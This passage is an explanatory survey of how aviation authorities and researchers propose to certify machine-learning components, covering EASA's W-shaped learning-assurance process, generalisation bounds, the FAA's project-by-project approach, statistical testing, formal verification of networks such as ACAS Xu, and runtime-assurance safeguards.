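EASA set out its process in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. The paper is not yet binding, but it describes what the agency expects from companies seeking approval. It turns the V into a W. The first V runs from the component's requirements down through data and training, then up to a check of the trained model. The second runs down as developers convert the model for the aircraft's computer, then up through tests on that computer and in the complete system. Everything without machine learning follows the ordinary V in parallel.

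The process also needs a new unit of engineering. Aviation standards divide a system into items of software and hardware, and EASA places the machine-learning component between the system level and the item level. In the landing system, this component would contain the detector and the code that prepares its images.

| Stage | Main objectives | Evidence from the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Component requirements | DA-02 to DA-07 | Requirements for the component, its ODD and its data, which experts have reviewed |
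| Data management | DM-01 to DM-07 | Records of sources, labels and processing, and checks of the finished datasets |
| Model design and training | LM-01 to LM-07 | The chosen architecture and settings, training curves and generalisation bounds |
| Checking the trained model | LM-08 to LM-16 | Test results, and analyses of stability and robustness |
| Implementation | IMP-01 to IMP-05 | A list of every change to the model and its effect on behaviour |
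| Checking that performance survived | IMP-06 to IMP-10 | The same tests on the converted model, with an explanation of any difference |
| Integration | IMP-11, IMP-12 and DA-10 | Tests on the target computer, with the real interfaces, and in the whole system |

In practice, developers repeat many of these stages several times, and EASA's process allows for that. Objective DA-01 requires them to write a plan for the whole process in advance.

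### Requirements and data

The component's requirements look fairly conventional. Under DA-02, they cover performance, reliability, security, interfaces and the ability to recognise inputs from outside the component's domain. DA-03 adds the component ODD. DA-04 is less familiar because it calls for requirements on the data, including their origin, accuracy, resolution and labelling. For the runway detector, one such requirement might limit the distance in pixels between a labelled corner and the true one.

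Some requirements emerge only during development. The developers may discover, for instance, that the detector becomes unreliable below a certain contrast. DA-08 requires them to report such findings back to the engineers responsible for the system and its safety assessment, who may not have known about the limit.

Data management provides a different form of traceability. EASA wants an unambiguous trail from each dataset back to its sources, with every processing step reproducible. An investigator could then establish which photographs were used to train the detector, but not which of them led it to mistake a motorway for a runway. The trail therefore replaces only part of the traceability engineers lost when they stopped writing the code themselves.

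DM-07 concerns whether the datasets are complete and representative. A complete dataset covers every part of the component ODD. One method EASA suggests is to divide the domain into boxes and count the images in each. Splitting each of the six quantities in the approach cone into ten ranges gives one million boxes, before accounting for the airport, the time of day or the brightness of the image. A representative dataset contains each condition in the right proportion. Standard statistical tests can check this for a single quantity such as altitude, but EASA accepts that nobody can codify every possible background in an image.

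The two properties can also conflict. A dataset with realistic proportions contains few approaches near the edge of the cone, and if developers equalize the numbers in every box, it no longer resembles ordinary traffic. They may need a separate test set for each property.

EASA funded research into these checks through MLEAP, a two-year project by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis. *MLEAP Final Report*, by Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, identifies more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness. The researchers tried several methods on tables, images and speech. None of the methods could isolate even some of the factors, and the analysis of speech data gave no helpful results. The researchers still found the methods useful for structuring an assessment, but every method needed rigorous expert analysis. An authority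 that accepts a dataset under DM-07 therefore relies heavily on expert judgement.

Under DM-06, developers divide the data into training, validation and test sets. For safety-related uses, EASA expects the test set to share no data point with the other two, and ideally to come from real data, with synthetic data where appropriate. Developers could scatter the frames of a landing video at random across the three sets without breaking the rule against shared data points. But consecutive frames are almost the same picture, so the detector would be tested on scenes it has practically seen before, and its score would overstate its performance. Developers can avoid this by keeping each flight, or better still each runway, in a single set.

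### Training the model and checking the result

Before training starts, the applicant describes the network's architecture (LM-01) and sets requirements for the training itself (LM-02), including the loss function, the settings, the starting values of the weights and the expected performance on each portion of the data. During training, the applicant records how the loss falls. Under LM-07, the applicant provides evidence that the training is reproducible and that the type of model suits the task. A model that is too simple will miss real patterns, while one that is too flexible may fit chance features of its training images, so that a slightly different set of images would produce a noticeably different detector.

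The developers then run the trained detector on the test set and send the result to the safety assessment (LM-09). This is the first measurement of the finished model on images it has not learned from. EASA warns that if the developers respond to a poor result by changing the data or the settings, the test set may no longer be valid, because its results have influenced the design. They may then have to collect a new test set, which is expensive if it consists of real landings.

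Under several further objectives, developers test how fragile the result is. For LM-11, they can replace some training images, add labelling errors or start from different weights, and see how much the outcome changes. For LM-12, they disturb the inputs slightly, as a noisy sensor would. LM-13 covers adverse conditions such as snow and fog, inputs from outside the domain, and images designed to cause errors.

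EASA considers mathematical proof a promising way to meet LM-13, but Belkacem and colleagues found that most proofs of robustness and stability are local. Such a proof might show that the detector will still find the runway in one particular photograph if no pixel changes by more than a small amount, without showing the same for other photographs. The exceptions were models with few inputs, where researchers could sometimes verify the whole input space.

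Under LM-16, which closes this stage, the applicant confirms that the checks were complete. Part of the evidence is that the performance tests covered all pairs of ODD parameters. Unlike structural coverage, this measures how varied the conditions were, so one test case cannot satisfy it. But it is much weaker than filling every box, which would take at least a million images. Six quantities with ten ranges each form 15 pairs with 100 combinations per pair, or 1,500 combinations in total. Each image covers 15 of these, and a few hundred well-chosen images could cover them all. Tests that cover only pairs could miss an error that occurs only when the aircraft is far away, banking steeply and pitched well down at the same time. EASA asks for more on stability, where the evidence has to cover the whole component ODD.

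### Moving the model onto the aircraft

Developers train networks on powerful machines with software that is often unsuitable for an aircraft. To install the detector, they freeze its weights, remove everything used only for training, and convert the rest into a form the aircraft's computer can run. IMP-01 covers the requirements for this work, such as memory, maximum calculation time, and how far the converted model's outputs may differ from the original's.

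Even rounding can change the detector's output. Suppose it reports a runway when its confidence is above 0.5, and the aircraft's computer stores confidence in steps of 1/256. A confidence of 0.501 then rounds to exactly 0.5, and the detector no longer reports the runway. Under IMP-04, the applicant has to identify every such change and assess its effect. If developers alter the model in a way that affects its behaviour, such as by removing some of its connections to save memory, EASA requires the altered model to return to the learning stage and repeat those checks.

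From here the existing software and hardware standards apply (IMP-05), and they fit quite well because a frozen network is a fixed calculation. They fit less well when the network runs on a graphics processor, as many do. EASA notes that existing guidance does not account for some features of these chips, such as the complex ways concurrent tasks can interfere with each other.

The applicant next has to show that the model still performs as well after conversion. IMP-06 requires a check that the conversion has not damaged the properties established earlier, and for IMP-08 the developers rerun the test set and explain any difference from the first result. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that engineers have to assess the model in the software or system where it will run, because they cannot make this comparison by inspecting individual items.

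For IMP-11, the developers test the component on the aircraft's computer, then inside its subsystem with the real sensors or representative interfaces. Finally, for DA-10, they return to conventional engineering and verify each of the component's requirements in the complete system. The process therefore answers part of the whole-system argument, but these last tests would reveal joint misses by two detectors only if the hazard analysis had led someone to write a requirement about them.

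The W-shaped process also covers changes after approval. If an airport-specific function has to work at another airport, EASA treats this as a change of installation. The applicant can reuse the description of the architecture but has to revisit the data and repeat most of the learning objectives, including the tests. Developers therefore have a procedure to follow when a frozen model has to work in new surroundings, as long as someone recognises that they have changed.

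### What a generalisation bound promises

Most of these checks concern images the developers already have. The more ambitious LM-04 calls for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", mathematical limits on how much worse the model could perform on new inputs.

Let E_in be the detector's error rate on its training images and E_out its expected error rate in operation. The generalisation gap G is the difference between them, |E_out − E_in|. A bound is a statement that G is smaller than some value ε with a probability of more than 1 − δ. For example, with ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, the developers can be 99 percent confident that the two error rates differ by less than two percentage points. The probability is taken over the random selection of training images.

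The classic way to calculate a bound uses the VC dimension d, named after the mathematicians Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It measures how flexible a family of models is. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether an image contains a runway, it is the size of the largest set of images that the family could label in every possible way by adjusting its weights. With N training images, the version that EASA gives is

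G < √[(d·log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N].

More images tighten the bound and greater flexibility loosens it. With δ = 0.01 and natural logarithms, the formula gives these results:

| VC dimension | Training images | Limit on the gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 million | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 1 million | 23 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 83 |
| 1 million | 124 billion | 1 |

The VC dimension of a neural network usually grows with its number of weights, so the last two rows are the relevant ones for large image networks. A limit of 83 points is correct but useless, since a detector with no training errors could still be wrong on most real approaches. The bound is this loose because it has to hold for every model that training could have selected from the family, including models that only memorised their images. The trained detector may be far better, but developers cannot establish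 that with this formula. EASA concludes that bounds for large models are often too large unless developers have an unreasonable amount of training data.

In their experiments for MLEAP, Belkacem and colleagues got precise bounds for moderately sized networks, which gave them some confidence that behaviour on the test data would persist. Their results for deep networks were inconclusive. They also warned that some measures used to predict generalisation are negatively correlated with it, so a developer who relied on one of them could choose the worse model.

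Until better bounds are available, EASA allows applicants to calculate a bound from the test set instead. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the network, because the network wasn't trained on the test images. Hoeffding's inequality implies that the true error rate exceeds the rate measured on n independent test images by at most √[log(1/δ) / (2n)], with confidence 1 − δ. With 10,000 images and δ = 0.01, this is about 1.5 percentage points. If the detector missed the runway in 1 percent of those images, the developers could be 99 percent confident that its true miss rate was below about 2.5 percent. This method requires a large additional test set, and 10,000 frames from a few dozen landings would not count as 10,000 independent images.

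This number is more useful than the VC bound, but distribution shift undermines both. A bound calculated from Google Earth scenes would not cover images from real cameras. Both bounds also limit only the average error. Belkacem and colleagues ask how the errors of a 95 percent accurate model are distributed, which matters a great deal for a landing system. Errors in isolated frames may be harmless if the system combines many frames, but the same number of errors concentrated at one airport could make the system unusable there. They recommend supplementing bounds with simulation, statistical tests and analysis of individual errors.

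### A good process and a bad detector

Tight bounds for large networks would give a developer who completed the process a strong guarantee about the product. Without them, critics can object that a well-run process does not show that the model is good. A team could document every image, review every label and repeat every training run, and still produce a detector that mistakes motorways for runways. The FAA has raised a similar concern about the draft industry standard, which it thinks emphasises development processes over evaluation of the deployed model.

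The objection has some merit, because the premise behind conventional software assurance does not hold for a component with a known error rate. EASA acknowledged in 2024 that operational experience with its guidance was still limited, so no service record yet supports the claim that learning assurance leads to safer models.

Defenders can reply that the process includes tests of the product. LM-09 requires measuring the performance of the trained model, IMP-08 requires the same for the converted model, and both results go to the safety assessment. If the test set contains motorways, a problem with motorways should appear in those results. In their presentation to the FAA, SAE International and EUROCAE describe their draft as "performance-based" for this reason, and equate safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting a certain amount of error.

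Supporters of extending the lifecycle can also argue that a test score means little unless the examiner knows how the component was developed. An examiner who receives only a detector and a score of 99 percent cannot tell whether the training data contained near-copies of the test images, or whether the developers tried fifty versions and submitted the one that did best on the test. The examiner could check both with records of the data and training. This argument for examining the process is narrow, though, because an authority with its own secret test set could avoid both problems without reading the developer's records.

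The reply is weaker on how to set the pass threshold. According to the same presentation, a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. But a detector that is allowed to miss 1 percent of runways counts as correct even if it misses that many. EASA leaves applicants to define and document acceptable levels for most measures, since these depend on the use. The W-shaped process can therefore show whether a detector met its threshold, but it adds no new method for deriving that threshold. Whether the threshold is strict enough depends on the safety assessment.

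### The limits EASA has set

Defenders would also start cautiously, with uses where a bad model can do limited harm. In Issue 2 of its concept paper, EASA accepts only models that finish learning before they enter service, and under LM-02 the applicant has to confirm that the system cannot learn online. EASA excludes items at assurance levels A and B for now because applicants do not yet have ways to meet some of the hardest objectives at those levels. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, the highest level EASA allows is D, partly because generalisation bounds are even less mature there.

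Under the usual aviation rules, designers who provide two independent ways of performing a level B function can sometimes develop both to level C. EASA does not allow such reductions for items within a machine-learning component, so a company could not use a learned detector developed to level C in a level B function by pairing it with a conventional instrument. The correlated misses of two obstacle detectors show why this restriction is sensible, at least until engineers can demonstrate that a learned part and its partner fail independently. EASA intends to revisit the restriction as experience grows.

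These limits make the approach easier to defend, but success with advisory functions at level C or D would not show that the same evidence is enough for a system whose undetected error could destroy an aircraft.

### Rules still in draft

EASA is now turning its guidance into regulation. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, which EASA calls Level 1 and Level 2 AI. These levels describe how much authority the system has and are separate from assurance levels A to E. EASA expects the new material to maintain the current level of safety. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments.

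A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gave 2026 as the planned year, but in September Ryan still described it as a future step. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. Issue 2 centred on offline supervised learning. Proposed Issue 3 adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and logic) and Level 3 systems (where the human user may be remote or absent).

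The industry standard, ED-324 / ARP6983, is meant to give companies an agreed way to carry out learning assurance. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) presents the lifecycle at the standard's core and compares existing guidelines with its list of objectives. Only three of the guidelines covered more than half the list. Because the comparison uses the committee's own objectives, it indicates how much the standard would add, but not whether meeting all of those objectives is enough.

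The standard has taken longer than planned. SAE's first ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. The text is still a draft, and EUROCAE plans to follow it with supporting information and worked use cases in mid-2027. The draft that SAE International and EUROCAE presented in 2025 also does not quite match EASA's limits. For air traffic management, it covers software up to the second-strictest assurance level, which Issue 2 of the concept paper initially excludes.

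Car makers already have a published counterpart to the W-shaped process. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends two existing standards, ISO 26262 on malfunctions and ISO 21448 on hazards that can arise without a malfunction. Like the W-shaped process, it covers requirements for the learned part, data, development and testing, and it also includes measures during operation. It puts more weight on an assurance argument that the developer builds for the particular vehicle, whereas EASA uses a list of objectives scaled to the assurance level. It does not settle what the pass mark should be because, as Nolte and colleagues observed, it offers no specific method for linking vehicle safety to the performance of the learned part.

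European companies do not have to wait for the final rules, because EASA can approve individual projects under special conditions based on the concept paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that several manufacturers had applied this way and expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. No such approval appears in EASA's September 2026 account of its work, which lists guidance, a rulemaking proposal and research, or in Ryan's report from the agency's AI conference that month. Unless an approval has gone unannounced, no learned component has yet reached certification in Europe through the W-shaped process.

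## The case for judging the finished model

Other engineers would put less weight on how a model was developed. Once training ends and its weights are frozen, a network is a fixed mathematical function, and they would approve it based on what tests and proofs establish about that function. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) quotes Kyle Ford, an engineer at the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, describing the property they rely on as "Same input, same output every time". Ford added that pilots do not care whether a function uses a neural network or conventional software, as long as it works and warns them when it fails.

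This view has been most influential in the United States, where the FAA and Collins have agreed on how to show that one small network meets the existing rules.

### Learned and learning systems

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, separates "learned" systems, which stay the same in operation, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. Developers can assure a learned system once, before it enters service. They may record data in flight and use it to train a better version, but that version needs its own assurance. Nobody could qualify every version of a learning system, so developers would have to show that the learning itself is safe. The FAA treats this as a research problem and expects it to remain one until at least mid-2027.

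The FAA divides the work for learned systems into two steps. Developers first have to show that the model, which the agency describes as "just a mathematical function", performs as expected. They then implement it in software and hardware, a step the FAA considers entirely traditional. The first step is the hard one, and the FAA suggests extensive stress tests of the model, followed by further tests of the system and the aircraft. It has also proposed that industry write a standard for validating some models as black boxes, judged only by their inputs and outputs.

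Freezing the weights makes a test result repeatable, but it does not extend that result to other inputs. A fixed function can give the right answer for two similar inputs and a wrong one for an input between them. Approving the finished model therefore means making a claim about inputs that nobody tested.

### Approving one project at a time

EASA wrote general guidance before approving any learned component, while the FAA is starting with individual projects. The FAA uses issue papers to record how it and an applicant have agreed to handle a novel certification question. It wants the first projects to be low-risk, such as advisory functions at level D, experimental aircraft and small drones. Once several issue papers cover similar uses, the FAA plans to turn them into position papers and eventually into general guidance. The roadmap scheduled the first position papers for early 2026.

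The FAA has explained its general expectations to industry in a series of technical meetings. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics of a trained model. Applicants have to set requirements for each and provide evidence that the deployed system meets them. The tests in the table are examples for a hypothetical network that recommends cruise altitudes and takes the aircraft's weight as an input.

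| Characteristic | What it describes | What a test could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the modelling data | Run the network on its training examples and measure how many feet its answers are off |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Enter an impossible weight and check that the system gives no recommendation |
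| Expected error | The error when the model makes predictions | Measure the difference in feet on new, randomly chosen flights |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is | Work out the highest error rate that the test results are still compatible with |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes | Add 100 kg to the weight and check that the altitude does not jump |
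| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data cover all valid input values | Divide each input's range into intervals and look for combinations without examples |

Precision and expected error can differ widely if a network has memorised its training examples. Confidence depends on the amount of testing, as do the bounds that EASA lets applicants calculate from a test set.

The FAA's definition of behaviour is narrower than the aviation industry's concern about unintended functions. If the runway detector mistakes a motorway for a runway on a clear day, the input lies inside the operational design domain, so this counts as an error rather than as unintended behaviour. Developers could then meet the requirement on average error without discovering that the detector makes this mistake. The FAA acknowledges the wider problem in its roadmap, where it calls innocuity (the absence of harmful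 side effects from anything in the system that nobody asked for) the largest challenge for AI and proposes research into the kinds of aberrant behaviour that learned models show.

The list also leaves open what score is good enough. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA paper written to inform the FAA, gives a longer catalogue but leaves the same question open. It covers evidence on requirements, data, performance and implementation, but explicitly sets aside how much evidence a component of a given criticality would need.

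### A network that recommends cruise altitudes

The best-documented American case is Collins's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests the optimal altitude to the pilot. A conventional algorithm can do this, but it requires a lot of computation, so Collins used a compact neural network. Ford told the panel that the function was not a new capability and that Collins wanted to test the certification path.

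Collins and the FAA deliberately chose a level D function, which let them work out what evidence a neural network needs without exposing flights to much risk. A poor recommendation might waste fuel, but the pilot decides whether to follow it.

Collins began with a white paper containing three kinds of evidence, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe:

- the network's architecture and intended use, including its operational design domain;
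- the training data, how Collins collected and curated them, and the training procedure, with its tools and settings;
- test results on accuracy, reliability and the criteria for the advisory function.

After more than a year of work, the two sides agreed on a means of compliance, an accepted way of showing that the function meets the airworthiness rules. The FAA recorded it in an approved issue paper that applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the agency's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment. The agreement did not relax the assurance requirements for the network on the grounds that it was only a software sub-component.

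The case shows that the FAA can fit a neural network into its existing regulations. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, go further and conclude that such algorithms can be certified. An issue paper supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because it establishes how an applicant may show compliance, and the equipment still has to pass. Bezzecchi and colleagues also describe the types of evidence without giving the size of the network or its test results, so other companies cannot tell how demanding the FAA was.

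The white paper also covered the training data and procedure, so the FAA did not judge this network by its outputs alone. In practice, the American approach overlaps with EASA's learning assurance but gives more weight to the finished product.

The case is most useful as a precedent for networks that replace an existing calculation. A developer who still has the original algorithm can compute the correct answer for any input and generate as many test cases as the budget allows. The runway detector can only be checked against images that people have labelled. The FAA lists fast approximations of equations separately from image recognition and the perception of surroundings, and wants to study an example of each.

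### Low criticality and low complexity

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, had already argued that a level D network needs no new rules. They would train the network before software development starts and hand it over as a set of low-level requirements. In DO-178C, high-level requirements describe what the software should do, while low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to turn directly into code. Treating a network as low-level requirements is reasonable, since its weights and arithmetic specify exactly what the code must calculate.

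At level D, DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements, so developers do not have to trace the weights to anything. Structural coverage does not apply either. Only nine of the standard's 43 verification objectives apply at this level. Developers write ordinary high-level requirements, such as a maximum error in the recommended altitude, and test the finished code against them with normal and abnormal inputs.

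The argument is sound as a reading of the standard, but the result depends on how engineers classify the weights. They could instead treat the weights as a data file that the software loads, but DO-178C would then require them to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider impossible for a large network. The proposal shows that level D has never required the evidence that engineers cannot produce for networks. It offers no new way of finding unintended functions, and the traceability problem returns at level C because that level includes objectives for low-level requirements.

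Low complexity may offer a second route to certification. In conference slides titled *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Darren Cofer (2023) of Collins agreed that engineers could treat level D software as a black box and test it against its requirements, perhaps with some added information on the operating domain, the data and the architecture. He also suggested that small networks could qualify at higher levels, up to level A, if they take only a few numerical inputs with known limits. They would need the full learning assurance process and a justification that they contain no unintended behaviour, which could come from mathematical proof or extremely dense testing.

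Dense testing can cover every possible input to such networks. Suppose a network has four inputs and the system rounds each to one of 100 values before the network receives it. There are then 100⁴, or 100 million, possible combinations, and a computer that checks 10,000 a second can try them all in less than three hours. But even a small greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, allows 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Cofer therefore expected that complex networks, including those that process images, would not yet be able to meet the objectives.

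### Tests on random samples

Engineers can't try every input, but they can test a random sample and calculate what the results imply about the rest. In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) propose making this the core of certification. The three work at a software research centre in Hagenberg, the University of Linz and the inspection company TÜV Austria. They were responding to a draft of the EU's AI Act, which they thought required a great deal of documentation but no testable level of quality. They define functional trustworthiness as the part of trustworthiness that depends directly on what the trained function does, and they name three conditions for establishing it.

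The first is a precise definition of the application, written as a procedure for drawing one random example at a time. For the runway detector, testers might choose a random landing from all those the airline will make in a year, then a random moment in its last three nautical miles, and take the picture with the specified camera. Nobody can write the probability of every possible image as a formula, but two independent engineers can follow the same instructions. A list of permitted conditions, like the approach cone, is not enough because it does not specify how often each condition occurs.

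Developers next have to derive minimum performance requirements from a risk analysis. Suppose the safety assessment allows an undetected wrong position in one landing in a million, and a separate check catches 999 of every 1,000 wrong positions. The detector may then produce a wrong position in one landing in 1,000, provided that the check does not tend to fail on the same landings. Nessler and colleagues point out that this reverses ordinary risk management, because the likelihood of a failure is a target the model has to meet rather than a given.

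Finally, after training has finished, testers draw independent samples by the agreed procedure and count the failures. No information about these samples may reach the developers beforehand, even through an engineer who remembers them. Nessler and colleagues therefore reject fixed test sets for certification, which goes further than EASA's warning about reusing a test set after a poor result.

They are equally critical of rules about training data. In their view, developers should be free to select, duplicate or invent training examples, because only testing the final model can show whether the choice was good. They call rules that restrict this freedom "at best futile and at worst counterproductive". EASA's requirement for complete and representative data is hard to reconcile with that position.

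Random testing deserves priority when the question is how often a model fails in normal use. It is much weaker for rare conditions. If one landing in 10,000 combines low sun with a wet runway, a random test of 1,000 landings has about a 90 percent chance of including no such landing. A reviewer who examines the training data might notice that it has none either. Testers would also need a very large number of samples to show with high confidence that the failure rate is low.

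Nessler and colleagues allow testers to sample critical conditions more heavily if they correct for it afterwards. Suppose that 1 percent of landings are in haze but testers take half of their samples there, and that the miss rate is 8 percent in haze and 0.2 percent in clear air. The overall rate is 0.01 × 8 + 0.99 × 0.2, or about 0.28 percent, whereas the uncorrected average would be 4.1 percent. Oversampling haze gives a far better estimate of the miss rate there from the same number of images, but someone has to know in advance that haze matters.

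The result also holds only for the application the testers defined. Nessler and colleagues describe distribution shift as an unsolved problem for certification. They exclude deliberate attacks because an attacker does not choose inputs at random.

### How a program proves something about a network

Formal verification can cover every input in a region, including those that no sample would contain. Engineers specify a set of inputs X and a condition P on the output. A program then tries to prove that the network's output f(x) satisfies P for every x in X, usually by searching for a counterexample, an input in X whose output violates P. Showing that none exists proves the property.

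A network with two hidden nodes is enough to show the main methods. It has one input, x, between −1 and 1. The first node calculates max(0, x), the second calculates max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. Engineers want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

The quickest method, bound propagation, computes the range of possible values layer by layer. Each node's value lies between 0 and 1, so the output is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because the calculation allows both nodes to reach 1 at the same time, which cannot happen.

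A solver can remove this error by considering each case separately. If x is positive or zero, the second node gives 0 and the output is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first node gives 0 and the output is −x, which is also at most 1. The output never exceeds 1, so the property holds. But the number of cases can double with every node, so a network with 300 hidden nodes has up to 2³⁰⁰ of them, or roughly 10⁹⁰.

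Better bounds can avoid much of this work. Between −1 and 1, max(0, x) is never greater than (x + 1)/2, and max(0, −x) is never greater than (−x + 1)/2. When the program adds these limits, x cancels out and leaves 1, which proves the property without considering any cases. Modern tools combine the methods, splitting into cases only where bounds like these do not suffice.

### From collision avoidance to image networks

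The classic application is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers stored the advice for each situation in a table of about 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for an aircraft's computer. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace the table, and together they take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 hidden nodes and about 13,000 weights. It takes five numbers describing the distance, direction, heading and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

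In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University checked ten properties of these networks with Reluplex, a solver that splits a problem into cases only when it has to. One property was that a network must never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks the group tested. It also found inputs that violated some other properties. Each proof covers a continuous range of distances, angles and speeds, so it establishes more than any number of simulated encounters could.

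Cofer reports a later study that used Marabou, Reluplex's successor, to check a different collision-avoidance network, from Boeing. The solver confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but found that it does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. If engineers had checked only the first property, their proof would have been valid but the network would still have been dangerous. They learned about the second case because someone had thought to specify it as a property to check.

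Collins and EASA applied similar methods to a network that estimates the remaining useful life of equipment. They checked its stability, robustness and monotonicity, which means that the output moves in only one direction as a given input increases. Engineers can easily specify such properties for functions with a few meaningful inputs. For instance, a cruise-altitude network should never output an altitude above the aircraft's ceiling.

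Tools have since handled much larger networks. By 2025 the problems at VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, had included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, roughly 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. But the properties tested on these larger networks are much more modest. For image classifiers, the tools typically attempt local proofs that cover small changes to one photograph, which Belkacem and colleagues found to be the norm. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on American research that ended in September 2024, still called for "significant advancements" in assurance and certification before safety-critical use.

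Even a complete proof covers only the network as the solver represents it. Solvers commonly assume exact arithmetic, but the aircraft's computer rounds its results, so developers also have to show that the property still holds with rounding.

### Properties that nobody can write in pixels

For cameras, the main obstacle is defining which inputs to check, and larger computers would not remove it. To prove that a car's detector finds every pedestrian, engineers would have to define the input set X as all images that contain one. An image is a list of brightness values, and nobody can state which lists show a pedestrian, given all the possible clothes, postures, backgrounds and kinds of light. Engineers who could do so would already have a program that recognises pedestrians and would not need the network. In contrast, the ACAS Xu network's inputs already measure the quantities the property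 describes, so "directly ahead and approaching" translates into limits on an angle and a heading.

Proofs of robustness avoid the need for the definition by starting from a labelled photograph. If the person in the photograph takes one step to the left, thousands of pixels change by large amounts, and the new image lies far outside the region that the proof covers. Engineers can repeat the proof around more photographs, but they have no proof about the images in between.

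Cofer suggests measuring how complete a training set is in "scenario space" rather than "pixel space". Engineers would describe a scene by quantities such as the runway's position, the time of day and the amount of cloud, and a computer would draw the images. In principle, engineers could also state properties in these terms, but the result would then depend on how closely the drawn images match what a real camera records.

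## The case for containing the model with independent safeguards

Engineers can easily state that a car must not hit whatever is in front of it, even though nobody can state in pixels what a pedestrian looks like. Advocates of containment would therefore put a simpler part next to the learned model, develop it by conventional methods, and let it overrule the model. The authority could then certify the simple part to the level the function requires and ask much less of the model.

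Control engineers have worked on this idea since the 1990s under the name Simplex architecture. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces it to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues and to Lui Sha's 2001 description of "using simplicity to control complexity". Aerospace engineers now usually call it runtime assurance, and *GURU* (2026) cites uses in flight control and spacecraft. Collins Aerospace made an ambitious claim for the approach in its 2020 slides, *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems*, accepting that a learned component may still contain surprises but arguing that the surrounding architecture keeps them from affecting safety.

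### How the switch works

The standards body ASTM International has written the pattern down for aircraft, mainly drones. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), numbered F3269, divides the system into five parts:

- The complex function does the main job. It can be a neural network, a bought-in component or anything else that nobody developed to accepted aviation standards.
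- The input manager checks incoming data for impossible or inconsistent values before the other safeguards use them.
- The safety monitor compares the behaviour of the complex function, or of the whole aircraft, with set limits.
- The recovery function is a trusted backup that can keep the aircraft safe.
- The switch passes on commands from either the complex function or the backup, as the monitor directs.

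Suppose a neural network is driving a car at 50 km/h towards a stationary obstacle. The car has the brakes from the earlier contract example, which take half a second to respond and then slow it by 7 metres per second every second. The monitor measures the distance ten times a second. For speed v, response time t, interval Δ between checks and braking rate a, the monitor has to switch to the brakes at a distance of at least

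v(t + Δ) + v²/(2a).

With these figures the result is about 22 metres, rising to about 72 metres at 100 km/h. The monitor needs only speed and distance, so its designers can verify it without knowing anything about the network.

The switch to the backup has to happen well before an accident. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. ASTM therefore separates the threshold that triggers the switch from the bounds that the system must never cross. If the system crosses those bounds, the safeguards have failed. Once the backup takes over, it may bring the system back below the threshold and return control to the network, or it may hold the system between the threshold and the bounds.

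Designers must also work out where the safeguards apply. ASTM defines their coverage as the conditions in which both a monitor and a backup work. If the distance sensor works by day and night but engineers have shown that the emergency braking works only on dry roads, the safeguards cover only dry roads, and the designer has to ensure that the car uses the network only there.

The pattern moves the rigorous work from the model to its safeguards. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped draft the standard, explain that the safeguards need the same assurance level as the function they protect. A network performing a level A function needs a level A monitor, switch and backup. This is worthwhile if those parts are simple. Also, according to Hobbs and colleagues, verifying the safeguards doesn't become harder as the model grows, and engineers don't have to repeat it when they change the model.

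In principle, independent safeguards could even allow models that keep learning in service, which EASA currently excludes and the FAA leaves to research. One of the standard's examples, contributed by the FAA software specialist Mike Vukas, is an autopilot that learns in flight, backed up first by a conventional recovery function and then by the pilot.

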